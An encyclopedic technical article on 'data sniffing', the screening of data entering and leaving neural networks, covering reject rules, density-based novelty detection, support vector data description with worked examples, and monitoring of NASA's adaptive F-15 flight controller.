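# Data sniffing: screening what enters and leaves a neural network

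## What data sniffing is and how a monitor is judged

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. It multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through simple curves. Its designers choose the weights by fitting the network to examples. The network then returns an answer for any input of the right size, however little the input resembles the examples, because no step in the arithmetic checks for familiarity. The output can even hide the fact that an input was abnormal. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes the sigmoid curve, which flattens out at both ends, so a unit built on it turns an extremely large input into an output of ordinary size. Engineers can't simply trust the network's own confidence scores either, because a model can give a wrong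 output with high confidence, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out.

Testing before deployment reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003) lists tests on data similar to the training data among the few ways to verify that a network has learned its task. Such tests reveal little about how the network handles other kinds of data. In a 2019 survey cited in Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, engineers named uncertain behaviour on untested data among the main difficulties of machine learning. If the network keeps learning after deployment, a stretch of bad data can also change its weights and worsen its later answers to good data.

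Data sniffing means monitoring the data that enters and leaves a neural network in order to flag or block data that could degrade the network or its results. The name comes from work around 2002 on a NASA flight controller whose neural network kept learning during flight. Much other work does the same job under other names, such as novelty detection and runtime monitoring. Data sniffing is different from packet sniffing, which is better known. A packet sniffer captures the traffic on a computer network so that a person or a program can examine it; the one in *Agents and neural networks for intrusion detection* (2008) cuts the traffic into segments and sends them on for analysis. Data sniffing is used to decide whether a neural network may use a piece of data, or whether the rest of the system may act on the network's output.

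### One data point through the loop

An aircraft's controller might receive readings of speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) twenty times a second. Each set of readings is one data point. Before the flight, engineers fit an input monitor to nominal data, meaning readings from normal conditions. During the flight, the monitor scores how abnormal each new point is, for example by its distance from the centre of the nominal data, and passes the point to the neural network if the score is below a threshold.

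Designers have several options for handling a point above the threshold. The monitor can let the point through with a warning. It can drop the point, so the controller must use the last good reading or an estimate. It can let the network use the point for its current answer but not for learning. Or it can trigger a simpler or safer fallback behaviour that doesn't use the network.

The network then computes its result, and an output monitor checks it before anything on the aircraft moves. The monitor may apply a plain limit on how large a correction the controller will accept, or compute a score like the one used at the input. This second check is useful because a network can produce a bad result from ordinary readings. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (V&V is verification and validation, the engineers' term for checking software), Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues proposed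 a framework in which a novelty detector screens the learning network's inputs and outputs, and separate safety monitors keep unsafe adjustments out of the controller. Other monitors read the network's inner layers, and Ferreira and colleagues group these with input and output monitors.

### Wrong answers and spoiled learning

The harm a monitor has to prevent depends on whether the network still learns. Mackall and colleagues distinguished pre-trained networks, whose weights stay fixed in operation, from online learning networks, which adapt as they run. If a fixed network keeps no memory of earlier inputs, a bad reading causes only one bad answer. That answer may crash an aircraft, but it doesn't affect how the network responds to later readings.

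Online learning removes that protection. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe the update that nearly all such learning algorithms share, which amounts to

new parameter = old parameter + gain × learning error

where the learning error is typically the gap between what the sensors measured and what the model predicted, and the gain sets how far each error moves the parameter. Suppose, as a toy case, that a single parameter predicts the measurement directly and stands at its correct value of 2, with a gain of 0.1. One glitch produces an error of 50. The parameter jumps to 7. Every later reading is sound, and each removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the system needs 38 good readings to bring the parameter back to within 0.1 of the truth. At twenty readings a second that is nearly two seconds of wrong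 answers to correct data.

A real controller may do worse than this, because its wrong commands also affect the readings it learns from next. Jacklin and colleagues warn that if the learning goes wrong, the commands to the aircraft can swing widely and the pilot may lose control.

The two harms need separate defences. An output monitor that blocks a bad command prevents the wrong action but leaves the altered weights in place. Excluding a reading from learning protects the weights, but the network still uses that reading to compute its output. Engineers can also monitor the learning itself. NASA's Ames Research Center built a Confidence Tool that, according to Jacklin and colleagues, estimates the variance of the network's outputs during learning. A controller can use that estimate to decide when to stop and restart adaptation. A small variance suggests a reliable output, but the tool cannot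 show whether the learning has settled on the best solution available or only on one better than its neighbours.

Designers add online learning so that a network can cope with conditions nobody foresaw, and data from those conditions is unfamiliar by definition. A monitor that withheld all unfamiliar data would protect the network from harmful training data, but it would also prevent the network from learning to handle new conditions.

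### Kinds of outlier

An outlier is a data point that lies far from the nominal data by some stated measure. Impossible values, such as a speed below zero, are the easiest to deal with because a fixed limit catches them and can be set without statistics. Sensor faults are harder because a faulty sensor often keeps reporting values within its limits. For cameras, Ferreira and colleagues give shifted pixels and random noise as examples, and suggest retuning the sensor or switching to a backup.

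A transient is a brief disturbance that leaves no lasting change in the system, such as a burst of sensor noise over a few readings. A monitor has to distinguish transients from lasting changes. Liu and colleagues simulated two lasting changes on an F-15 fighter: a stabilator (a movable tail surface) stuck at three degrees, and a wing aileron missing half its surface. The readings after such a failure are unusual but accurate, so the network should learn from them.

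A transient and a failure may look identical at the first odd reading. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, separated them by how long the novelty lasted and how large it was, so that transients never reached the learning network. They acknowledged that this is difficult, because it may take time to see that a disturbance is passing, while extreme variation needs a response as quickly as possible.

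New kinds of object pose a different problem. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network that labels street scenes and was trained on images with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot label it correctly, even with a cleaner image or a second camera. The system therefore has to recover without a better guess at what the object is.

An input can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way, such as a truck lying on its side on a road. In flight data, an example might be an airliner at cruising speed with the high angle of attack of a slow landing approach. Each value is normal on its own, so separate limits on speed and angle accept the point. Only a monitor that scores the readings jointly can reject it.

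Lastly, someone may make the data to cause harm, for example by painting black lines on a road so that a car's network mistakes them for a lane. Attackers can design such data to get past general-purpose monitors, so it is treated as a separate subject.

### Unusual data and hazardous data

Ferreira and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source or process than the training data, is not always dangerous, and that data from the training distribution is not always safe. Yet much of the research in effect equates "unusual" with "hazardous", because it tests whether monitors can recognise out-of-distribution data.

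A monitor that measures only unfamiliarity can reject inputs the network handles correctly and accept inputs it gets wrong. For example, a pedestrian detector trained in summer may meet people in winter coats. If it still finds them, the images are unusual but harmless, and a monitor that rejects them interferes needlessly. Errors also occur on familiar inputs. The best image classifier on the ImageNet leaderboard that the survey consulted was right close to 91% of the time on pictures from the same distribution as its training set. A monitor that measured unfamiliarity perfectly would have passed all the pictures the classifier mislabeled, about nine in a hundred.

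Ferreira and colleagues prefer to judge a monitor by how well it detects incorrect predictions. That is the better standard for a network with fixed weights, but it is incomplete for one that learns in use, because the network can produce a good answer from a reading and still learn the wrong thing from it.

Jacklin and colleagues describe how this happens. When an adaptive controller is performing well, its commands hardly vary, and most of the variation left in the measurements is sensor noise. The learning algorithm then relates tiny changes in the commands to that noise and, if left alone, tends towards a model in which the controls have no effect. No single reading is an outlier, and every output may be correct until the aircraft has to manoeuvre.

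### Thresholds and error rates

A monitor accepts or rejects data by comparing its score with a threshold. The detection rate is the share of hazardous data that the monitor rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable data that it rejects. Moving the threshold to improve one rate generally worsens the other. Liu and colleagues used a detector that measured distance from the centre of the nominal data, and found that it caught fewer outliers when they tolerated greater distances. They concluded that a threshold needs testing within each specific domain.

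The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate. Engineers can estimate it from normal operation alone, by setting aside some nominal data and counting how often the monitor rejects it. To estimate the detection rate, they need examples of hazards, and they have only those that somebody has recorded or thought to simulate. A quoted detection rate of 95% therefore means that the monitor caught 95% of the hazards in that collection.

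Researchers often compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that the monitor scores a random hazardous item as more abnormal than a random acceptable one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

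Suppose three acceptable readings score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two hazardous ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The hazardous reading has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.4 catches both hazards but raises a false alarm on one of the three acceptable readings, while a threshold of 0.7 raises no false alarms but misses one hazard. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common hazards are, though how common they are can matter more in operation than anything else about the monitor.

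### When hazards are rare

The simulated flight data of Liu and colleagues came at 20 points a second, or 72,000 an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that one point in 10,000 is hazardous and that a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Such a monitor would usually have an AUROC of 0.95 or more and would look excellent in a table of results.

| In one hour | Points | Rejected by the monitor |
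|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | about 7 | about 7 |
| Acceptable | about 71,993 | about 3,600 |

The monitor catches nearly every hazard, but it also raises a false alarm once a second on average, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are right. Better detection would barely raise that percentage, since there are only seven hazards to find. The false alarm rate has to fall a long way instead. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could reject no more than about one acceptable point in 10,500.

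One way to reduce false alarms is to judge several readings together. If false alarms were independent, a rule that waited for three rejections in a row would cut them from 3,600 an hour to about nine. They seldom are, because whatever made one reading look odd is usually still there a twentieth of a second later, so the actual reduction is smaller. The rule also misses any hazard that lasts for only one reading. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes a related scheme, in which the monitor carries a score forward from one input to the next, raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold tuned on data, and then typically resets the score to zero.

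How much false alarms matter depends on what the monitor does with a rejected point. If it only keeps the point out of training, a 5% false alarm rate means the network loses a twentieth of its good training data, which probably does little harm. If each rejection sounds a warning in the cockpit, the same rate will soon lead the pilot to switch the monitor off.

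## Early checks for unfamiliar data, 1970 to 2001

Long before engineers put neural networks into aircraft, researchers in pattern recognition were asking when a machine should withhold its answer. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, such as those on cheques, and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss, or with the fewest errors at a given rate of rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, set out the best rule for rejecting and the relation between rejections and errors. The rule uses only the classifier's result, so it works as an output monitor.

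### When a classifier should abstain

Suppose a classifier gives a probability for each character that a mark on a cheque might be, and call the highest of these p. If the machine answers, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. If it abstains, a clerk has to read the mark. Assuming that a correct answer costs nothing, abstaining is cheaper on average when

p < 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

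If an error costs five times as much as the clerk's time, the machine should abstain whenever p is below 0.8. The costs determine the threshold, so nobody has to tune it on examples.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejections. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold slightly from 0.8. The newly rejected marks all have a highest probability of about 0.8, so the machine would have misread about one in five of them. Adding up the expected errors for each small increase from 0.8 to 1 gives the number of errors among the marks the machine accepts at 0.8, without anyone checking its answers.

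All of this depends on the probabilities being right. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, applied the rule to neural networks, provided their outputs represent probabilities. Designers can train a network to produce such outputs, but these then reflect the mix of classes in the training set. In Bishop's example, a network sorts medical images into normal and tumour. Tumours are rare among the people screened, so designers may add extra tumour images to the training set.

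Suppose tumours make up half of the training images but only one in a hundred real cases, and the network gives a new image a 0.9 probability of tumour. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so without a correction the machine would diagnose a tumour. To correct the output, Bishop divides each class's probability by its share of the training set, multiplies by its true share, and rescales the results to add up to one. Tumour comes to 0.9 ÷ 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.018 and normal to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.198, so the real probability of a tumour is about 8%, and the uncorrected diagnosis would probably have been wrong.

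Other errors in the probabilities are harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this worked better on images from several remote sensors.

These remedies all concern classes that the classifier knows. Bishop expected most errors where classes overlap, because no class has a high probability there. But data unlike anything in the training set can give one class a very high probability. For example, a machine might sort two equally common types of rod by length. One type averages 4 cm and the other 6 cm, and the lengths of each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With a threshold of 0.8, Chow's rule rejects rods between about 4.3 and 5.7 cm, which could be either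 type. It accepts a 15 cm rod, because the calculated probability that the rod belongs to the longer type is 0.999999998.

The arithmetic is correct, but it answers the wrong question. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class as

P(class | x) = p(x | class) × P(class) ÷ p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the input x, meaning how common such inputs are. At 15 cm the density of long rods is about 10⁻¹⁸ and that of short rods about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Both types are practically impossible at that length, but one is far less impossible than the other, and dividing by p(x) removes everything except that comparison. A real network may not even follow the formula so far out, since no training example constrained it there, and its confidence could be high or low by accident.

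### Error bounds from nearby data

In *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds*, Leonard, Kramer and Ungar (1992) built a network that estimates how reliable each of its predictions is. They started from the radial basis function network. Each unit in such a network has a centre, which is a point in the input space, and responds strongly to inputs near its centre and hardly at all to distant ones. The network's output is a weighted sum of these responses.

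Each unit in the validity index network covers a neighbourhood of inputs, and the training data in that neighbourhood can show how reliable the network is there. With each output, the network gives an error bound and a measure of how dense the training data are around the input. Together, these indicate where the network fits its data poorly and where it is extrapolating.

A simplified calculation shows why the error bound and the density measure are both useful. Suppose 100 training points lie near one unit and the network's errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. The average error there is uncertain by about 2 ÷ √100, or 0.2. If only four points with the same scatter lie near another unit, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ √4, or 1. Far from every unit there are no errors to average, so only the density measure can give a warning. A wide bound where data are plentiful suggests noise or a poor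 model, while low density means the designers need more data from that region.

The method is limited to units that each respond to one neighbourhood of inputs. A sigmoid unit responds to everything on one side of a dividing line, however far away, so its training errors are a poor guide to the error at any particular place. The bound also holds only if the relation between input and output has not changed since training. If an aircraft loses half an aileron at a familiar speed and altitude, the bound stays narrow because plenty of old data lie nearby, but the prediction is now wrong.

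### Modelling where the training data lay

Bishop proposed modelling the density of the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density is low. This check works with any kind of network and brings back the p(x) that Bayes' rule divides out. He presented the work at a conference (Bishop, 1993, *Neural network validation*) and in a journal (Bishop, 1994, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*). His concern was that industry was reluctant to use neural networks because engineers could not easily show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use.

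Bishop tested the idea on the monitoring of pipelines that carry a mixture such as oil, water and gas. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks* describes a task of this kind, in which instruments send several gamma-ray beams through the pipe and a neural network works out from the readings how the oil, water and gas are arranged and how much of each there is. The arrangements vary widely, so one missing from the training set could easily occur in service. Bishop used this application to study how the novelty of an input related to the reliability of the output, and to demonstrate a numerical measure of novelty. An engineer could then measure novelty during operation, but a single application can't establish what density is dangerously low in others.

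The simplest density model, called a Parzen estimate, places a small bell curve on every training point and averages the curves. The result is high where many curves overlap and close to zero far from all of them. For the rods, this model would reject the 15 cm specimen at any sensible threshold.

Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined a density model with a classifier to diagnose equipment faults, where the training data rarely include every fault. He used Bayes' rule to weigh known classes against unknown ones, which requires a prior estimate of how likely each is. Suppose one rod in a thousand is of an unknown type, and unknown rods are equally likely to have any length from 0 to 20 cm. A 6 cm rod then has only a 0.02% chance of being unknown, while a rod just over 10 cm is more likely to be unknown than known. If the assumed share falls to one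 in a million, this threshold rises only to about 11.5 cm. A rough guess at the share is good enough here because the bell curve falls so steeply. The assumed shape of the curve matters more, and the data provide the least evidence about its far tail.

Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, tried to reduce the number of thresholds a designer must set by hand. They represented a system's normal states by a mixture of bell curves, adding curves during training, and reused the training threshold to decide whether later data were novel. They applied the method to finding epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

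Bishop listed two other sources of uncertainty, the network's parameters and noise in the values it learns to predict, which a density check doesn't measure directly. Densities are also hard to estimate when each data point contains many measurements. Dividing seven measurements into ten ranges each gives ten million cells, most of which would be empty even in a large data set. Later researchers nevertheless fitted density models to images, which contain thousands of values. Density estimates are least reliable near the monitor's threshold, where accuracy matters most, because few points fall at the edge of the data.

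### The smallest sphere around the data

A monitor that only accepts or rejects needs just a boundary, not the density everywhere. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, proposed drawing the smallest sphere that contains the nominal data and rejecting whatever falls outside it. Their method, now known as support vector data description (SVDD), is a one-class classifier, meaning that engineers fit it to nominal data alone. *Uniform object generation* gives the reason for choosing the smallest sphere, which is that a monitor that accepts less space should be less likely to accept an outlier.

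Call the nominal points xᵢ, the centre of the sphere a and its radius R. A sphere that had to contain every point would stretch to reach a single bad reading in the nominal data. Tax and Duin therefore give each point a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre may exceed R². The method then minimises

R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every point. The constant C sets the price of leaving points outside. With a high price the sphere grows to include strays, and with a low price it shrinks and leaves them out.

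To solve the problem, Tax and Duin attach a weight αᵢ to each point's constraint, using the standard method of Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivatives to zero gives three conditions. The weights add up to 1, the centre is the weighted average a = Σ αᵢxᵢ, and no weight is negative or greater than C. Substituting these back leaves a problem in the weights alone, which is to maximise

Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

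where xᵢ·xⱼ is the ordinary dot product and the second sum runs over all pairs. This expression is the variance of the points around their weighted average. The method thus spreads the weight so as to make the variance as large as possible, which moves it to the outermost points and leaves the rest with none.

| Position of a nominal point | Its weight |
|---|---|
| Inside the sphere | 0 |
| On the boundary | from 0 to C |
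| Outside the sphere | C |

Points with non-zero weights are called support vectors, and they alone determine the sphere. A monitor has to store only these points and compare new data with them, which saves time when readings arrive many times a second. C limits how many points can lie outside the sphere. Every point outside has weight C and the weights add up to 1, so there can be at most 1/C of them. With 1,000 nominal points and C = 0.02, no more than 50 can lie outside.

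### Bending the boundary with a kernel

A sphere often fits normal data poorly. For example, an aircraft might have two normal states, fast with a low angle of attack and slow with a high one. On a rescaled chart of speed and angle, these states lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The smallest sphere containing both, here a circle, has its centre at (0, 0) and a squared radius of 2. The dangerous combination of high speed and high angle, at (1, 1), is also at a squared distance of 2 from the centre, so the monitor accepts it.

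Tax and Duin solve this by replacing every dot product with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. They preferred the Gaussian kernel

K(x,y) = exp(−(x − y)²/s²)

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. The replacement is equivalent to moving the data into a space of many more dimensions and drawing the sphere there. Translated back to the original chart, the boundary can bend around the data or split into separate islands. They also considered a polynomial kernel, but it magnifies large distances, so the most remote points dominate and the accepted region becomes very large.

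With the Gaussian kernel, the monitor accepts a new point z when

1 − 2Σ αᵢK(z,xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ,xⱼ) ≤ R²

The left side is the squared distance of z from the centre in the new space. Only its middle term, a weighted sum of the similarities between z and the support vectors, depends on z. To find R², engineers compute the same expression for a support vector on the boundary. For the two flight states with s = 2, R² is about 0.43. The dangerous combination now scores about 0.83, which is greater than R², so the monitor rejects it.

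The units also affect the result. If one measurement is altitude in metres and another is an angle in degrees, differences in altitude will far outweigh differences in angle, so engineers have to rescale the data before fitting the boundary.

### A worked example

The whole calculation fits on a line with two nominal points, −1 and +1, and a kernel width of 2. The similarity between the points is exp(−4/4), or about 0.368. They are mirror images of each other, so each has a weight of 0.5. The last term of the acceptance rule is then

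0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368) ≈ 0.684

Putting z = 1 into the rule gives R² = 1 − (1 + 0.368) + 0.684, or about 0.32, and the monitor can now score any new point.

| New point z | Similarity to −1 | Similarity to +1 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.13 | accept |
| 1.2 | 0.298 | 0.990 | 0.40 | reject |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.368 | 1.30 | reject |

The accepted region runs exactly from −1 to +1. Outside it, the score rises and then levels off at about 1.68, because the similarities can't fall below zero. A reading of 30 therefore scores almost the same as one of 300. The score works well for deciding whether a point is unfamiliar, but poorly for judging how far outside the region it lies.

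### Choosing the width and the threshold

The kernel width determines how far the monitor generalises from the nominal points. If the width is 1 instead of 2, R² is about 0.49 and the midpoint z = 0 scores about 0.77, so the monitor rejects it. The monitor accepts the midpoint only at widths above about 1.28. At a width of 0.5, it accepts almost nothing except the two nominal points.

Whether to accept the midpoint depends on what the two nominal points represent, which can't be determined from the points alone. If −1 and +1 are readings of a quantity that varies smoothly, zero is an ordinary value and rejecting it is a false alarm. If they are the two settings of a switch, zero may mean the switch has jammed halfway, in which case accepting it is a miss.

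Tax and Duin showed the same effect on 20 artificial points drawn from two overlapping clusters. As they increased the width from 0.5 to 12.5, the number of support vectors fell and the boundary became more like a plain sphere. At very small widths, every point becomes a support vector with equal weight, and the method becomes a Parzen estimate with a threshold.

They proposed choosing the width by way of the false alarm rate, which they estimated as

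number of support vectors ÷ number of nominal points

The estimate comes from leaving out one nominal point, fitting the sphere again and checking whether it still accepts that point. Leaving out an interior point doesn't change the sphere, so the point is still accepted. Leaving out a support vector lets the sphere shrink, and the point ends up outside. With 30 support vectors among 1,000 points, the estimate is 3%. If that is too high, the designer increases the width. In the worked example the estimate is 100%, which is reasonable for a monitor fitted to only two points.

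The estimated rejection rate can be too low for data from a continuous recording. Readings taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a sphere fitted without one of them is still fitted to its neighbours. This matters for flight control, where Liu and colleagues used SVDD to recognise abnormal data. Readings from another flight, in different weather, may be rejected much more often than estimated.

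In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) chose the false alarm rate in advance, then looked for a simple region of the input space that a new nominal point would fall outside with that probability. Their method separates the data with a flat surface in the kernel's space, whereas Tax and Duin used a sphere.

Engineers can still move the threshold after fitting the boundary. In the worked example, raising it from 0.32 to 0.45 widens the accepted region to about −1.32 to +1.32, so the reading of 1.2 now passes. Lowering it below 0.32 makes the monitor reject the nominal points.

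The looser threshold of 0.45 lets through more hazardous readings, but how many more depends on where those readings lie. Tax and Duin acknowledged that the designer has to assume this. If hazardous readings are spread evenly from −10 to +10, the monitor accepts about 13% of them instead of 10%, which might be worthwhile for fewer false alarms. If they all lie between 1 and 1.3, because a failing sensor drifts slowly away from its normal range, the monitor goes from catching all of them to catching none.

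## Filtering the data of NASA's adaptive F-15 controller, 2002 to 2006

Bishop's density check protected a network that had finished learning. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System was harder to protect because one of its networks kept learning in flight. The project aimed to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or some other change in its aerodynamics, and its test aircraft was a modified F-15B fighter. *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes the design shortly before the learning network first flew.

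### A controller that corrects its own model

To decide how far to move the aircraft's control surfaces, the controller needs a model of how the aircraft will respond. The model relies on stability and control derivatives, which are numbers that give the change in a force or turning moment for a small change in another quantity. For example, one derivative gives the change in the moment that pitches the nose up or down when the angle of attack changes. Damage alters the derivatives, and a controller that keeps using the old ones will move the surfaces too far or not far enough.

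Before flight, engineers trained a neural network on wind-tunnel data to predict 26 derivatives from the flight condition and the positions of the control surfaces. The network didn't learn during flight. Pilots who flew with it in 1999 found that the aircraft followed pitch commands less well than roll commands. The engineers suspected the wind-tunnel data, which described an earlier version of the aircraft with rectangular engine nozzles instead of round ones.

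A separate program, the parameter estimator, estimates the derivatives during flight by comparing the movements of the control surfaces with the aircraft's responses over the last ten seconds. A much shorter period would provide too little information, and a longer one would make the estimates slower to reflect changes. The controller often moves several surfaces together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. The estimator therefore calculates only 13 of the derivatives and takes the other 13 from the pre-trained network.

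The estimator has no memory beyond its buffer, and its results are usable only when the control movements disturb the aircraft enough. NASA added the online learning network to store corrections and recall them later:

learned correction = estimated derivative − pre-trained derivative

derivative sent to the controller = pre-trained derivative + recalled correction

Suppose the pre-trained network gives −0.010 for the pitching derivative, and after damage the estimator gives −0.006. The online network learns a correction of +0.004. Later the aircraft flies faster, the pre-trained value becomes −0.012, and the pilot holds the controls still, so the estimator cannot give a usable value. If the online network still outputs +0.004, the controller uses −0.008 instead of the undamaged aircraft's −0.012.

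### A network that grows as it learns

The online network is a dynamic cell structure, made of nodes and edges. Each node has a position in the space of flight conditions, such as a certain speed and angle of attack, and stores the corrections learned there. Two nodes are neighbours if an edge joins them, and old edges can fade. When a training example arrives, the learning algorithm finds the best-matching node and shifts it and its neighbours towards the example by amounts that the engineers set. If the error exceeds a set level, the algorithm adds a node.

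The engineers also scale the inputs to control which conditions count as similar. They typically give speed the most weight, followed by angle of attack. They would like more nodes where the corrections change quickly, such as near the speed of sound. An early version kept the corrections for all 26 derivatives in one large network, but it trained slowly, and learning about one axis of motion interfered with learning about another. The later design has five networks, one for each of the three turning moments and two forces.

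Hageman and colleagues tested the learning system in a simulator with an altered pitching derivative. The network received its first valid correction after four seconds, and the corrected derivative jumped close to the value calculated from the simulator's aerodynamics. By the end of the flight, the network had 19 nodes and 68 edges. When the pilot slowed down without working the controls, the estimates became unusable, but the network still recalled the right correction.

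They then used the learned values to control the simulated aircraft. Its pitch rate followed the pilot's commands fairly closely at first, but poorly after the engineers altered the aerodynamics at five seconds. At ten seconds they switched learning on, and the pilot made one set of pitch, roll and yaw movements to provide training data. The pitch rate followed the next pitch command very closely.

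Each example changes only nearby nodes, so a bad example should do limited damage unless it is the first. Untrained nodes started at zero, and the recalled correction sometimes jumped to one of them, so Hageman and colleagues copied the first valid correction to every node. This removed the jumps, but a wrong first correction would affect every flight condition. Later examples could repair only the nodes near the conditions in which the aircraft then flew.

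### The controller's own data checks

The controller already filtered its training data. Each estimate of a derivative needed a small enough relative error, and a small enough standard error for a set number of frames (a frame is one set of readings). The aircraft also had to have moved enough about the relevant axis. If one derivative failed, the software marked it as unknown, and the network trained on the others for that axis.

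These tests measure how precise an estimate is, not how familiar it is. If a faulty gyroscope exaggerates every pitch rate by 20%, the aircraft appears to respond about 20% more strongly to its tail surfaces than it does. The estimator can fit this false response closely, so the wrong derivative passes the tests and the network learns it.

The tests can also hold back data that the network needs. On recorded flight data, they passed no estimates during one series of control movements because speed and angle of attack were changing quickly within the ten-second buffer. A sudden failure might have a similar effect, since the buffer would mix readings from before and after it. The closed-loop simulation did not settle this because the engineers switched learning on five seconds after the aerodynamics changed.

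The estimates also depend on the pre-trained network. If one of the 13 derivatives it supplies is wrong, the estimator shifts its own 13 to compensate. The full set may then predict the aircraft's motion well even though several values are wrong. An unusual derivative error therefore does not prove damage to the part of the aircraft that the derivative describes.

### Data sniffing and the problem of useful novelty

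Yan Liu, Tim Menzies and Bojan Cukic used the name in *Data Sniffing - Monitoring of Machine Learning for Online Adaptive Systems*, a six-page paper for a November 2002 conference in Washington on artificial intelligence tools. dblp's list of the conference papers, *14th ICTAI 2002* (2002), places it in a session on machine learning. At the following year's conference, Liu, Gururajan and colleagues (2003) applied the smallest-sphere classifier to the same kind of system in *Validating an Online Adaptive System Using SVDD*. Later work from the group at West Virginia University describes the method in detail, using simulated F-15 data.

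On the F-15, protecting the network conflicted sharply with letting it learn. If the aircraft lost half an aileron, most readings might be unfamiliar, and a filter that blocked them all would leave the controller using a model of the undamaged aircraft.

Liu and colleagues therefore described the goal as diagnosing the novel data correctly, then deciding whether to block or permit it. An SVDD score is only part of that diagnosis, because it shows that a reading differs from the nominal data but not the cause. A broken sensor and a broken aileron can have equal scores.

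### Telling a transient from a failure

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* judges novelty by its duration and degree. It describes transients as disturbances that don't persist or may not affect performance, and failures as disturbances that do persist or have a major effect. Some events fit both descriptions, so a working filter needs a rule for them. For example, a violent jolt may have a major effect even if it lasts only a tenth of a second, and a control surface may stay stuck slightly out of place without the pilot ever feeling it.

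One possible rule adds up novelty over time. With the one-dimensional SVDD monitor from the worked example (nominal points at −1 and +1, a kernel width of 2 and a threshold of about 0.32), the filter would hold back every reading that scores above the threshold and keep a running total of the amounts by which the scores exceed it. If the readings returned to normal, the filter would discard the held readings and reset the total to zero. If the total reached 5, it would treat the disturbance as a failure and release the readings for learning.

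| Constant reading | Excess score per frame | Frames before release | Delay at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 63 | about 3.2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.3 seconds |
| 30 | 1.37 | 4 | 0.2 seconds |

A large deviation counts as a failure sooner than a small one, but even an extreme glitch has to last four frames to count, because the Gaussian kernel's score levels off far from the nominal data and no single frame can add more than about 1.37 to the total. Halving the required total to 2.5 would halve the time a reading of 1.2 takes to count as a failure, but the network would then learn from extreme glitches that lasted only two frames.

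Waiting is a drawback if the failure is real, because the controller uses the corrections it had before the damage until the filter releases the readings. The designer also has to decide what to do with the held readings. Releasing them gives the network more examples of the failure, but the earliest ones may come from the violent moments when the damage occurred and describe neither how the aircraft flew before the damage nor how it flies afterward.

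A single bad sensor reading stays in the estimator's ten-second buffer for ten seconds and may distort the estimates throughout. A filter that checked only the estimates could therefore misclassify a brief glitch as a lasting failure. A filter on the raw sensor readings could remove the glitch before it entered the buffer, but it might miss a failure that shows up only in the relation between the control movements and the aircraft's response.

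The 2006 study's answer was to monitor the learning at several time scales, combining immediate analysis with longer-term indicators from buffered data. According to the study, a disturbance's true effect may appear only after the network has trained on it. When that happens, an input filter can't make the right decision in time, however carefully engineers tune it, so they need other ways to detect when the learning has gone wrong.

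### What the simulator tests showed

Liu and colleagues tested SVDD with an F-15 simulator developed at West Virginia University. They fitted the boundary to 800 recorded frames of normal flight, or 40 seconds at 20 frames a second. Each frame was a point in seven dimensions. Four were sensor readings, including speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, angle of attack and altitude. The other three were differences between the estimated and pre-trained derivatives. The data fed one of the controller's five online networks.

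The researchers ran two 200-frame tests, introducing either the stuck stabilator or the half-missing aileron at frame 100. They converted each point's distance from the SVDD boundary into a probability-like novelty score.

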